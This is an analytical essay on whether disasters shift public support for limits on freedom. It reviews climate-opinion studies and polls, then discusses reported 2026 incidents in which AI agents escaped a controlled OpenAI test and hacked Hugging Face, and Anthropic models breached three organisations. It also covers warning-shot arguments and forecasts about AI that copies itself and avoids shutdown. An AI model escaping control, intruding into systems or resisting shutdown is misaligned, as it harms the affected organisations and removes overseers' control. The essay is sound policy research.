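Most people experienced COVID-19 as one long emergency that would eventually end, but climate change harms people repeatedly. Floods, fires or heatwaves kill people somewhere in the world every month, and many kinds of extreme weather are becoming more frequent and more severe. If disasters make publics accept limits on their freedom, people who suffer them repeatedly should gradually become more willing to pay for cutting emissions.

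Weather disasters also give researchers natural experiments, because a river can flood one village and spare the next. Climate policy limits freedom mostly through taxes and rules on fuel, heating and travel, so this evidence is much more relevant to limits on consumption than to surveillance or limits on sovereignty.

### Weather and opinion in surveys

By 2019 researchers had studied for over a decade whether weather affects people's views on climate change, without agreeing on an answer. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect from local temperatures and extreme weather.

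In 32 of the papers, researchers asked people whether they had experienced unusual weather or its effects, and in 27 of those, people who said yes tended to be more concerned about climate change. This is weak evidence that the weather caused the concern, because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to notice strange weather and blame it on warming. Studies that used weather records found weaker links. Some found that a hot week made Americans slightly more likely to believe in global warming, but the effect faded once the heat had passed. Rainfall made hardly any difference. Studies of particular disasters contradicted each other, even within one country. One team found that British flood victims thought about climate change much as their neighbours did, while another found that they were more concerned.

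Howe and colleagues argued that if unusual weather influenced opinion as much as party allegiance does in the United States, researchers would probably have noticed by then. They could not rule out a modest effect that builds up over time. Of the 73 papers they reviewed, 52 covered only the United States, and none measured a change in behavior.

A much wider survey has since filled part of the gap. In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) combined the answers of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population exposed to extreme weather in an average year over recent decades. They asked about five policies. Most people very strongly supported protecting forests and land (82 per cent) and expanding sustainable energy (75 per cent). Only 29 per cent felt the same about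 higher taxes on fossil fuels, and 22 per cent about taxes on high-emission foods.

For five of the seven types of weather, including floods, droughts and heatwaves, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of climate policy than people elsewhere. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in countries with more heavy rain, but both differences disappeared when the researchers accounted for land area and general belief in climate change. But people who thought climate change had worsened their country's weather were more supportive of the policies.

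Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that people who already want climate policy may be readier to blame the weather on climate change, so their findings don't establish that disasters build support once people understand their cause. Their measure of exposure varied only between countries, so the test rested on about 65 cases, however many people answered the survey. The researchers also didn't know who had personally been through a disaster, and an average over decades can't show what happens when disasters become more common. The study is decent evidence that living in a disaster-prone country does not by itself make people want climate policy, but it did not test the effect of a sudden shock.

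### Votes after floods and fires

As with the Swiss pandemic laws, referendums provide better evidence than surveys. Baccini and Leemann (2020), in *Do natural disasters help the environment?*, studied eight Swiss ballots on climate-related measures between 1998 and 2009. Using results from more than 2,800 municipalities, they tested whether a municipality was more likely to vote for climate protection if a flood or mudslide that caused at least 400,000 francs of damage had hit it in the previous twelve months.

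Villages beside lakes and rivers flood more often and may also have different politics, so simply comparing flooded places with dry ones would mislead. Baccini and Leemann first compared the change in a municipality's support for climate policy after a flood with the change in places that had stayed dry, and estimated that floods raised support by about 1 percentage point. When they gave more weight to dry municipalities that resembled the flooded ones in flood risk, landscape, rainfall and party support, the estimate was 2.3 points. Reassuringly, they found no effect on votes about the European Union or on climate votes held before the flood.

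A flood just before the vote added an estimated 9.4 percentage points to the yes vote, but this effect shrank by about 1 point a month until, after ten months, flooded and dry municipalities voted alike. The paper's summary gives an increase of up to 20 per cent, which is roughly the 9.4 points as a share of the usual yes vote of 42 per cent and applies only in the first days after a flood. Floods also raised turnout, so some of the change may have come from different people voting.

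Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020), in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, used the timing of California wildfires to see how a recent fire nearby affected voting on costly climate measures. Support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within 5 kilometres of a fire and hardly changed beyond 15 kilometres. Nearly all of the increase came from areas that vote Democratic.

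Hazlett and Mildenberger looked at four ballot measures in three elections. One, Proposition 87 in 2006, would have taxed California's oil producers at 1.5 to 6 per cent to raise $4 billion for clean energy. Voters rejected it by about 55 per cent to 45. The vote might have been very close if every home had been near a recent fire, but most Californians did not live within 5 kilometres of one. Those who did were often in Republican areas, where a nearby fire would have made little difference.

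These were results for neighbourhoods, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds. Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, tested individuals. In August and September 2025, they had 1,451 Americans choose repeatedly between options with different cash bonuses and carbon emissions. The emissions were real, because the researchers used the choices to decide how to trade emission permits. The odds that a Democrat would choose the option better for the climate were about twice those for a Republican. Extreme weather in the person's county during the previous month did not change this gap, and neither did extreme weather over periods of up to a year.

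The California result suggests that fires made people who already accepted climate science more willing to act on it, but Wyss and colleagues found no sign of such an effect in private choices. Perhaps a fire at the edge of town affects people much more strongly than a storm somewhere in the county. People may also treat a vote, which binds everyone, differently from a decision to give up their own bonus.

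### What comparing near with far can miss

In July 2021, ten weeks before a federal election, floods killed more than 180 people in western Germany. Hilbig and Riaz (2021), in *Natural Disasters and Green Party Support*, examined about 600,000 survey responses and the election results. They found that even severe local flooding had little or no effect on how important people thought climate change was or on support for the Greens. If any local disaster were going to help the Greens, this one should have, because it was so large and they were campaigning on climate change.

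In *Flooding the vote*, Arin, Devereux and colleagues tracked individual voters and reached a different result. After exposure to the flood, people who had not voted Green before were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do so, while earlier Green voters became less likely to. These opposite shifts do not easily explain why Hilbig and Riaz found so little effect. The Greens won only about 9 per cent of the vote in 2017, so they would have had to lose more than 40 per cent of their own voters to cancel a 4-point gain among everyone else. One of the two studies is probably wrong about the size of the effect, or the people Arin and colleagues tracked were unusual.

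Hilbig and Riaz suggest another explanation, which is that the floods changed opinion across the whole country, since Germans everywhere saw the ruined towns on television. If voters in Hamburg moved as much as voters in the flooded valleys, comparing the two groups would show no effect. Any study that compares people near a disaster with people farther away has this problem. In 2011 the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan led Germany, some 9,000 kilometres away, to shut its oldest reactors within days and to set a date for closing the rest. A study comparing Germans by their distance from Fukushima would not have detected this national reaction.

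The local studies therefore measure the effect of personal experience well, but they are poor at measuring the effect of news, which is how a catastrophe of the size Bostrom imagines would influence most voters.

### Relief and preparedness

Governments can also gain votes after a disaster without preparing for the next one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disasters. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by only about half a percentage point. Voters did not reward spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage.

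Politicians have more reason to fund relief than prevention, because a president gets credit for sending money to a flooded town but not for strengthening a levee that prevents a flood. Hilbig and Riaz likewise thought that German flood victims wanted relief more than climate policy. After Storm Vaia struck north-eastern Italy in 2018, the Lega, a party sceptical about climate change, gained support. Bocconi University's *Vaia and the Ballot Box*, which describes research by Simone Cremaschi and Piero Stanig, attributes this to voters rewarding an effective emergency response, which outweighed any new concern for the environment.

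The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who conclude that the public values preparedness more than legislators assume. This could be true alongside Healy and Malhotra's finding. People may sincerely favour preparedness when asked but not reward it on election day, because they rarely hear that it has happened. In that case, a politician who publicised preparedness work, such as a levee, might do better than those Healy and Malhotra studied.

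Either way, the problem is worse for the risk of human extinction, because a government could earn credit only for preparing, and preparation seems to win the fewest votes.

### What people say they would pay

If disasters add so little support, the existing level of support matters. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people in 125 countries. In it, 69 per cent said they would contribute 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

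*Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), a University of Bonn press release, reports that interviewers reached 129,902 people, by telephone in rich countries and face to face in poor ones. This unusually good sample avoids the main weakness of the online polls on global government.

Respondents badly underestimated how many of their fellow citizens would give 1 per cent. Their average guess was 43 per cent, according to Our World in Data, and the guess was too low in every country. Andre and colleagues consider this underestimate an obstacle in itself, since people are more willing to contribute when they expect others to. If they are right, telling people the true figure might raise support without a disaster.

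A less cheerful explanation for the gap is that respondents may have been predicting what other people would do, not what they would say. Someone who guessed 43 per cent could then be wrong about survey answers but right about behaviour. There is some evidence that the answers are related to behaviour. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), the supplement to the survey, compares them with real donations to a climate charity by 2,000 Americans, and those who said they would contribute 1 per cent gave more. But a single donation is much easier to make than a payment every month for life, and nobody in the survey had to agree on which tax would collect the money.

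### A fuel tax in France

In France, hundreds of thousands of people protested over that last question. The government had been raising a carbon tax on fuel since 2014, and the next increase, due in January 2019, would have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel and 3 cents to a litre of petrol. On 17 November 2018, more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across the country. Polls that month found about seven in ten French people sympathised with them. In early December the government suspended the increase and then abandoned it.

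A driver who used 1,000 litres of diesel a year would have paid about €65 more, or a third of 1 per cent of an income of €20,000. That is far less than the 1 per cent that most people in the world say they would give. But the increase came on top of earlier ones and a rise in oil prices, and it hit hardest in places without buses or trains. The government had also just abolished most of its wealth tax. Many protesters objected to who was paying, not necessarily to climate policy.

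Distrust made it difficult to win support for a carbon tax through compensation. In early 2019, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked French people about a carbon tax that would return all its revenue in equal payments to every adult (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022). Most households would have gained, but few respondents believed that theirs would, and a large majority rejected the plan.

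Recent extreme weather had not secured public support for climate policy either. The summer of 2018 was France's second hottest on record at the time. In October, a month before the first big protest, floods in the southern department of Aude killed at least 14 people.

### Two Swiss climate laws

Swiss voters rejected one climate law in June 2021 and accepted another two years later. Because the votes were close in time, comparing them helps show which kinds of limits people will accept.

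| | CO2 Act, 13 June 2021 | Climate and Innovation Act, 18 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Halve emissions by 2030, compared with 1990 | Reach net zero emissions by 2050 |
| Main measures | Higher levies on heating oil and gas, dearer petrol and diesel, a charge of 30 to 120 francs on air tickets | About 3.2 billion francs in subsidies for new heating systems and cleaner industry |
| Who would pay | People who burned fossil fuels or flew, with much of the money returned to the public | Taxpayers in general |
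| Turnout | 60% | 42% |
| Yes | 48% | 59% |

The 2021 law would have paid back much of its revenue, so a household with low emissions could have received more than it paid. Opponents called the law expensive, useless and unfair, and focused on the price of driving, heating and holidays. The 2023 law set a more ambitious final goal but imposed no new taxes or bans. It left any painful measures to later legislation, which opponents could also challenge.

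On the same day in 2021, 60 per cent of voters approved the COVID-19 Act, so roughly one voter in eight must have accepted the pandemic law and rejected or ignored the climate one. The pandemic law mostly paid out money in response to a danger everyone could see, whereas the climate law would have raised prices.

By 2023, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported gas look risky as well as dirty, and Swiss glaciers had lost about 6 per cent of their ice in 2022 alone. The 2021 ballot had also included two proposals to restrict pesticides, which brought out many rural voters, who tended to oppose the climate law. So the 11-point difference can't all be due to the way the laws were written. But a general awakening to climate change is not a convincing explanation either. In February 2025 about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have required the economy to stay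 within the planet's natural limits within ten years, a demand that seemed likely to cost a great deal.

In July 2021, a month after the first vote, severe floods struck Switzerland and several lakes overflowed. Flooding before the vote could have changed the result, but only if it had been extraordinarily widespread. The law fell short by 1.6 points, and a recent flood raises support by about 9 points where it strikes, so about one voter in six would have had to live in a newly flooded municipality for the law to pass.

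### Repeated harm and a single shock

None of this evidence suggests that the effects of separate disasters add up. If Baccini and Leemann's estimates hold for every flood, and each flood starts the same cycle again, a town that flooded once a year would be less than 4 points more favourable to climate policy on average. Howe and colleagues cite an index of American polls in which concern about climate change peaked in 2000 and again in 2017 rather than rising steadily as the country warmed. They also mention signs that people quickly come to regard unusual temperatures as normal, so some may not act when the danger becomes visible, contrary to what Giddens's paradox implies.

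A defender of the claim can reply that a flooded street is nothing like a ruined city. Climate change makes many floods more likely but is never the only cause, whereas people would have much less to argue about after a nuclear explosion. American opinion also shifted much more after the attacks of September 2001 than Swiss votes have after any flood. The objection is fair, and studies of weather cannot settle it. But they are evidence against the hope that a series of moderate accidents would have the same effect as one enormous one, because people have time after each accident to recover, find someone to blame and return to their usual party.

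Baccini and Leemann point out that a flood's effect on Swiss voters fades before campaigners could collect signatures for a new climate vote and parliament could debate the proposal. A flood can therefore help only a measure that was already on its way to the ballot.

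## Opinion on AI before and after the incidents of 2026

In the AI incidents of summer 2026, systems under test broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody died, but this was roughly the kind of warning shot that many people who fear AI had predicted. The companies announced what their systems had done, so there was less to argue about than after a flood, when victims can dispute whether climate change caused it. Where pollsters repeated their questions over the summer, American opinion about AI's dangers barely moved, and most people already wanted tighter control of the technology.

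### The argument over warning shots

People who expect AI to become dangerous disagree about whether an incident would help. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author once assumed that some event would prompt politicians to pass safety laws in time, but now doubts that a society with such poor sources of information can still take in a warning. Another essay, *My p(doom) is 17.42%*, is more hopeful. It argues that a year of visible smaller incidents has disproved AI safety researchers' fear that AI would go from harmless to lethal in one jump. But a gradual year doesn't rule out a jump later, and extra time helps only if people use it.

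*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours an immediate halt to work on more capable AI, lists what would have to go right for a warning shot to change policy. The event must happen early enough to matter. It must be vivid, sudden and surprising, and people must blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly. It must then turn them against further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

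Hostility is often the hardest of these to get. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove it, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Even if they did, governments would want AI to help fight the outbreak. If AI-guided weapons worked terrifyingly well, generals would buy more of them. A cyberattack on fuel or power supplies would be easier to trace to AI, but companies would reply that defenders need AI too, as Anthropic did after attackers used its Claude model in 2025. According to the essay, though, people might stop accepting this reply if the disruption went on long enough.

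In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different objection. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not fail clumsily and leave survivors to learn from it. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist had tricked an AI into helping him, for example, companies could say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

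Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID-19. Scientists could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, yet in August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing in most of the world. Their other comparison partly undercuts their worry about wrong lessons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI accident to ban superintelligence. If enough of them had wanted the ban beforehand, it would hardly matter whether the public had understood the accident correctly.

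*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI that kills patients in several hospitals by different means. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and the news fills with stories about ageing equipment. By the time anyone grasps the scale, many people have settled on an explanation. The scenario shows why a disaster might produce no shared moment of alarm, but because it is invented, it can't show how likely such confusion is.

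These writers also use different standards for success. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. We can't determine from surveys of the public whether an event has met that standard.

### How far forecasters would change their minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 experts worried about it in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and what their estimate would be if various things happened by 2030.

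| If this happened by 2030 | Median sceptic's estimate | Median worried expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No warning shot | 0.10% | 22% |
| A warning shot | 0.25% | 32% |
| Escalating deadly warning shots, one version of the question | 0.32% | 37% |
| Escalating deadly warning shots, another version | 1.30% | 17% |
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.00% | 25% |

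The sceptics would therefore still have thought catastrophe very unlikely after a warning shot, although 0.25 per cent is two and a half times their starting point. They gave a warning shot only a 3 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the project, reports that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move the sceptics more than theoretical arguments did. The last row fits this, since a finding by testers would raise their estimate tenfold even if no one had died.

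People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely can still support limits on AI. One sceptic in the study thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. If many sceptics think like this, advocates of restraint don't need an incident that greatly changes sceptics' estimates.

Escalating deadly incidents would make the worried experts more pessimistic in one version of the question and less pessimistic in the other. A median of 11 people can shift a good deal by chance, but both answers make sense, because the deaths would be evidence that AI is dangerous and might also force governments to act. Some of these experts thought an alarming test result could reduce the risk because it might force governments to act.

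### From the break-ins to the calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first what was happening, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

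In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had over 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI under control, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay in favour of slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with Amodei, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

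*Warning shots for AI existential risk* leaves autonomous AI systems to later research, but its conditions can be extended to them. The companies admitted what had caused the break-ins, and advocates had proposals ready. But the break-ins caused no fuel shortages or power cuts, and the details emerged piecemeal over several weeks. People who tend to find near-misses reassuring could also point out that nothing terrible had followed.

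### Questions that pollsters repeated

A poll taken after an incident can show a change in opinion only if pollsters asked the same question beforehand. Few did, and only one of the comparisons below clearly spans the whole summer.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control of AI (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | August 2025: about the same | October 2026: 62% |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | August 2026: 36% | September 2026: 39% |
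| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | February–March 2026: 65% | June–July 2026: 68% |
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative (Annenberg) | February–March 2026: 42% | June–July 2026: 39% |
| Opposes new data centres in own area (Annenberg) | February–March 2026: 49% | June–July 2026: 61% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 2025: 31% | 2026: 39% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 2023: 42% | 2026: 61% |
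| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 2023: 45% | 2026: 44% |

The question about losing control is the most useful because it matches what happened in July and Reuters/Ipsos asked it both a year before and three months after. The figure hardly changed, though it should have risen noticeably if the break-ins had frightened many people who had been calm. Fear could still have jumped in September and fallen back by October, as it did in Switzerland in the months after a flood, but such a brief change would be little help to anyone trying to pass a law.

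The 3-point rise in the share who see a negative impact on society is too small to interpret with confidence. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and the difference between two polls of that size has a margin of about 4 points. The August poll also came after the July disclosures, so it doesn't measure opinion before the incidents. But The Straits Times reports that the September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, which suggests that opinion worsened slightly over the year.

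Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best baseline, because the centre interviewed largely the same people twice. Of about 1,300 Americans in each round, 1,241 took part in both. The second round ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, so it measured opinion just before most people could have heard what had happened. About two-thirds of Americans, including 58 per cent of Republicans, already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither that share nor the share expecting AI to harm the country had changed significantly since the spring.

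Opposition to local data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, rose by 12 points in the same four months, the only clear change in the Annenberg figures. No disaster had happened, but people had begun to argue about noise and electricity bills in their own towns, and politicians had taken up the subject before the midterm elections. This suggests that a nearby nuisance can move opinion faster than a danger people know only from the news.

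Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a clear rise over a year in the share who think AI does more harm than good, but this only returned the figure to its 2023 level of 40 per cent. Gallup ran the earlier rounds in spring, and if it did so again in 2026, the change came before the incidents. Concern about jobs looks like a better explanation, because the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs also rose, from 73 to 79 per cent. Young adults, who have most of their working lives ahead of them, moved furthest. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who see more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 and then 47.

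The largest change is among liberals in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, but it happened over three years. In that time AI became far more capable, and Donald Trump, who promotes its rapid development, became president. Liberals may have become more worried partly because they distrust him, much as Republicans saw less need to sacrifice liberties once Barack Obama became president. Conservatives started out slightly more worried than liberals, and their level of worry didn't change. A frightening event that everyone interpreted the same way should have made both groups more worried.

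### Polls taken after the warnings

Several pollsters asked new questions in September and October. The answers describe a worried public but can't show when it became worried.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent of 1,277 American adults said it would be good to slow AI development and 13 per cent said it would be bad. The rest were unsure or didn't answer. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of respondents described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27 per cent as "about right" and 8 per cent as "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

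Similar majorities existed in July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. About three in four members of each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. An advocacy group has an interest in asking questions that produce such answers, and the 2026 wording was different, so the lower figure in 2026 does not show that support fell. But the 2023 poll makes it hard to argue that Americans wanted a slower pace only after AI systems had broken out of a test.

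Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Respondents could choose to pause AI development because AI was already advanced enough, or to continue it because more powerful systems would bring great benefits. According to the Ukrainian news site IRTAFAX (2026), 45 to 51 per cent in each country chose the pause and 31 to 40 per cent chose to continue. In the United States, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Support for a pause there was higher among people who had voted against Trump in 2024 (58 per cent) than among his voters (44 per cent).

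In the same poll, between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents in each country said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or posed a significant or moderate risk of doing so. That range combines very different beliefs, since "moderate" is the natural choice for somebody with no firm view. The Blaze reports that 17 per cent of respondents in the United States said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, equivalent to about 45 million adults. If they all meant it literally, they would be a large and desperate voting bloc, so many were probably expressing alarm rather than making a forecast.

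Poll results differ most on China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China does, based on a poll of 2,051 adults taken between 16 and 18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and slowing it down was more popular.

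People can consistently want to slow AI development and stay ahead of China, since both are possible if China slows down too. That would take an agreement and a way to check that each side keeps to it. As with the nuclear freeze, support could fall once people suspect the other side of cheating. Nearly half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

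### Separating the incidents from the warnings

Even a large change in opinion between June and October would not have shown the effect of the break-ins alone, because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came within about two months of the first disclosure, and the September polls followed within days. Among Reuters/Ipsos respondents, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also presents its findings as a response to a week of warnings.

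The break-ins also made the warnings more credible, and people who had heard the warnings could see what the break-ins might mean. An American who read in July that a computer program had hacked an unfamiliar company might have thought little of it until a researcher who built such programs said they could kill everyone.

The methods researchers used for floods and terrorist attacks don't help much here, because everybody in the country could read the same news and there was no unaffected group to compare with. A pollster who happened to be interviewing people every day in late July could do better by comparing those who answered just before OpenAI's announcement with those who answered just after it. The Annenberg interviews came close to allowing this but stopped too soon. A second comparison around Coxon's post in September would then give a rough idea of which event changed opinion more.

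Whether the break-ins or the experts' warnings changed people's minds matters for the claim that publics accept limits on their freedom only after catastrophe. If the break-ins did, that supports the idea that a warning shot can have the same effect as a disaster. If the warnings did, then people can respond to experts they believe without suffering harm first. That would count against the claim, although these experts were unusual in warning about their own employers' products, and few other dangers have such witnesses.

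### Limits on companies and limits on people

Nearly all these questions asked what companies or governments should do. People who want AI companies to slow down give up nothing they can see, and those who fear for their jobs may expect to gain. A slowdown resembles the Montreal Protocol in that respect. High support for slowing AI is therefore good evidence that people would accept limits on a few large firms, but poor evidence of whether they would accept limits on themselves.

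The second Annenberg round offers a little evidence about people who would have something to lose from regulation. Among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71 per cent of those who hadn't used it at all. Frequent users seem to want regulation nearly as much as non-users, though they may be thinking of rules that wouldn't affect their own use.

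A real pause would also have less obvious drawbacks, such as later medical treatments. In the spring, 57 per cent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to benefit medical research over the next ten years, and only 16 per cent expected it to do harm. None of these polls included a question on whether people would accept later treatments in exchange for slower AI development. The Associated Press poll found that about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would ever say that they want AI out of control, so this result doesn't show what they would give up to keep it under control.

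Limits on firms might not be enough in the long run. If dangerous AI systems could run on ordinary computers, governments would have to control what people did at home, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Pollsters could ask now whether people would show identification to use a powerful AI system, or let inspectors check privately owned computers. Support would probably be much lower than for slowing down a company, but the polls of 2026 don't show how much lower.

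### What governments did

American states had begun to regulate the largest AI developers before the incidents of 2026. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws are modest, and California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. Even so, legislators accepted limits on a powerful industry without a disaster and with rather little public attention.

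In September, Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the incidents by proposing a federal bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. Congress could not act quickly in any case, because the House of Representatives was in recess until after the elections of 3 November.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll nine days earlier, most respondents had wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and many had lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves. The public therefore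 got roughly the form of control it trusted least. Kingdon's theory would explain this by the fact that a voluntary agreement was ready. It needed no vote in Congress and no political sacrifice from the president, whereas a law would have needed time and allies.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Like the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the agreement requires little of either government, and neither gives up any power over its own companies.

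The European Union, by contrast, postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The law that did so took effect on 27 July, a week after OpenAI had traced the break-in to its agents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the same law banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. European governments had agreed on the delay before the incidents and kept to it after the news from America. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was promising talks with the leading AI companies and work with other countries on testing and early warning, IRTAFAX reports.

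American voters gave politicians little reason to act quickly on AI, and those who wanted it slowed down would have had trouble deciding whom to vote for in November 2026. In the Associated Press poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the subject and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats thought their own party would handle it better.

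## Campaigns about existential risk compared with climate advocacy

The Iraq war cost the United States more than analysts expected the country to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases that it never ratified. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, used this comparison to ask why Americans had reacted so strongly to terrorism and so weakly to climate change. He argued that people roughly weigh costs and benefits. Americans expected action against terrorism to protect them soon and at an acceptable price, but they expected climate policy to do little for them in the near future and weren't willing to pay much for it.

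Four things influence this calculation, in Sunstein's account: the availability heuristic, probability neglect, outrage, and myopia, by which he means giving too little weight to the future. He predicted that Americans would support significant climate measures only if the cost seemed acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps a striking incident, convinced them that they had much to gain fairly soon. So a disaster is one way to win support in his account, but a low price is another. Congress passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022 without any one disaster to prompt it, and the law relied on tax credits instead of a price on carbon. (In July 2025 Congress cut many of the credits short, so a low visible cost did not make the law safe.)

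His explanations apply unevenly to a risk that has never killed anyone. Availability still applies, because nobody can remember an example. Myopia depends on when people expect the harm, since someone who thinks AI could become uncontrollable within ten years is not being asked to make a sacrifice for her great-grandchildren. Outrage requires a culprit, so people could direct it at an AI company but not at an asteroid. Probability neglect requires strong emotion, so it may do little for campaigners until something vivid happens.

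One part of his account should favour campaigners against existential risk. Americans could tell themselves that climate policy would mostly help foreigners, but human extinction would kill Americans too. If people still aren't willing to pay much to prevent it, they probably doubt the danger or rarely think about it.

### From experts to the public

Opponents of nuclear weapons sought mass support from the start, as the world federalists did in the 1940s and the freeze campaign did in the 1980s. The organisations that later took up human extinction in general began with experts. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. For years they and their allies mainly tried to persuade academics, donors, officials and AI researchers. This made some sense when a few hundred people decided what the leading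 laboratories did and a clumsy public campaign might have made the subject a joke.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave campaigners on AI risk a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter attracted over 30,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. In May hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement was easier to sign than the letter because it called for no specific action.

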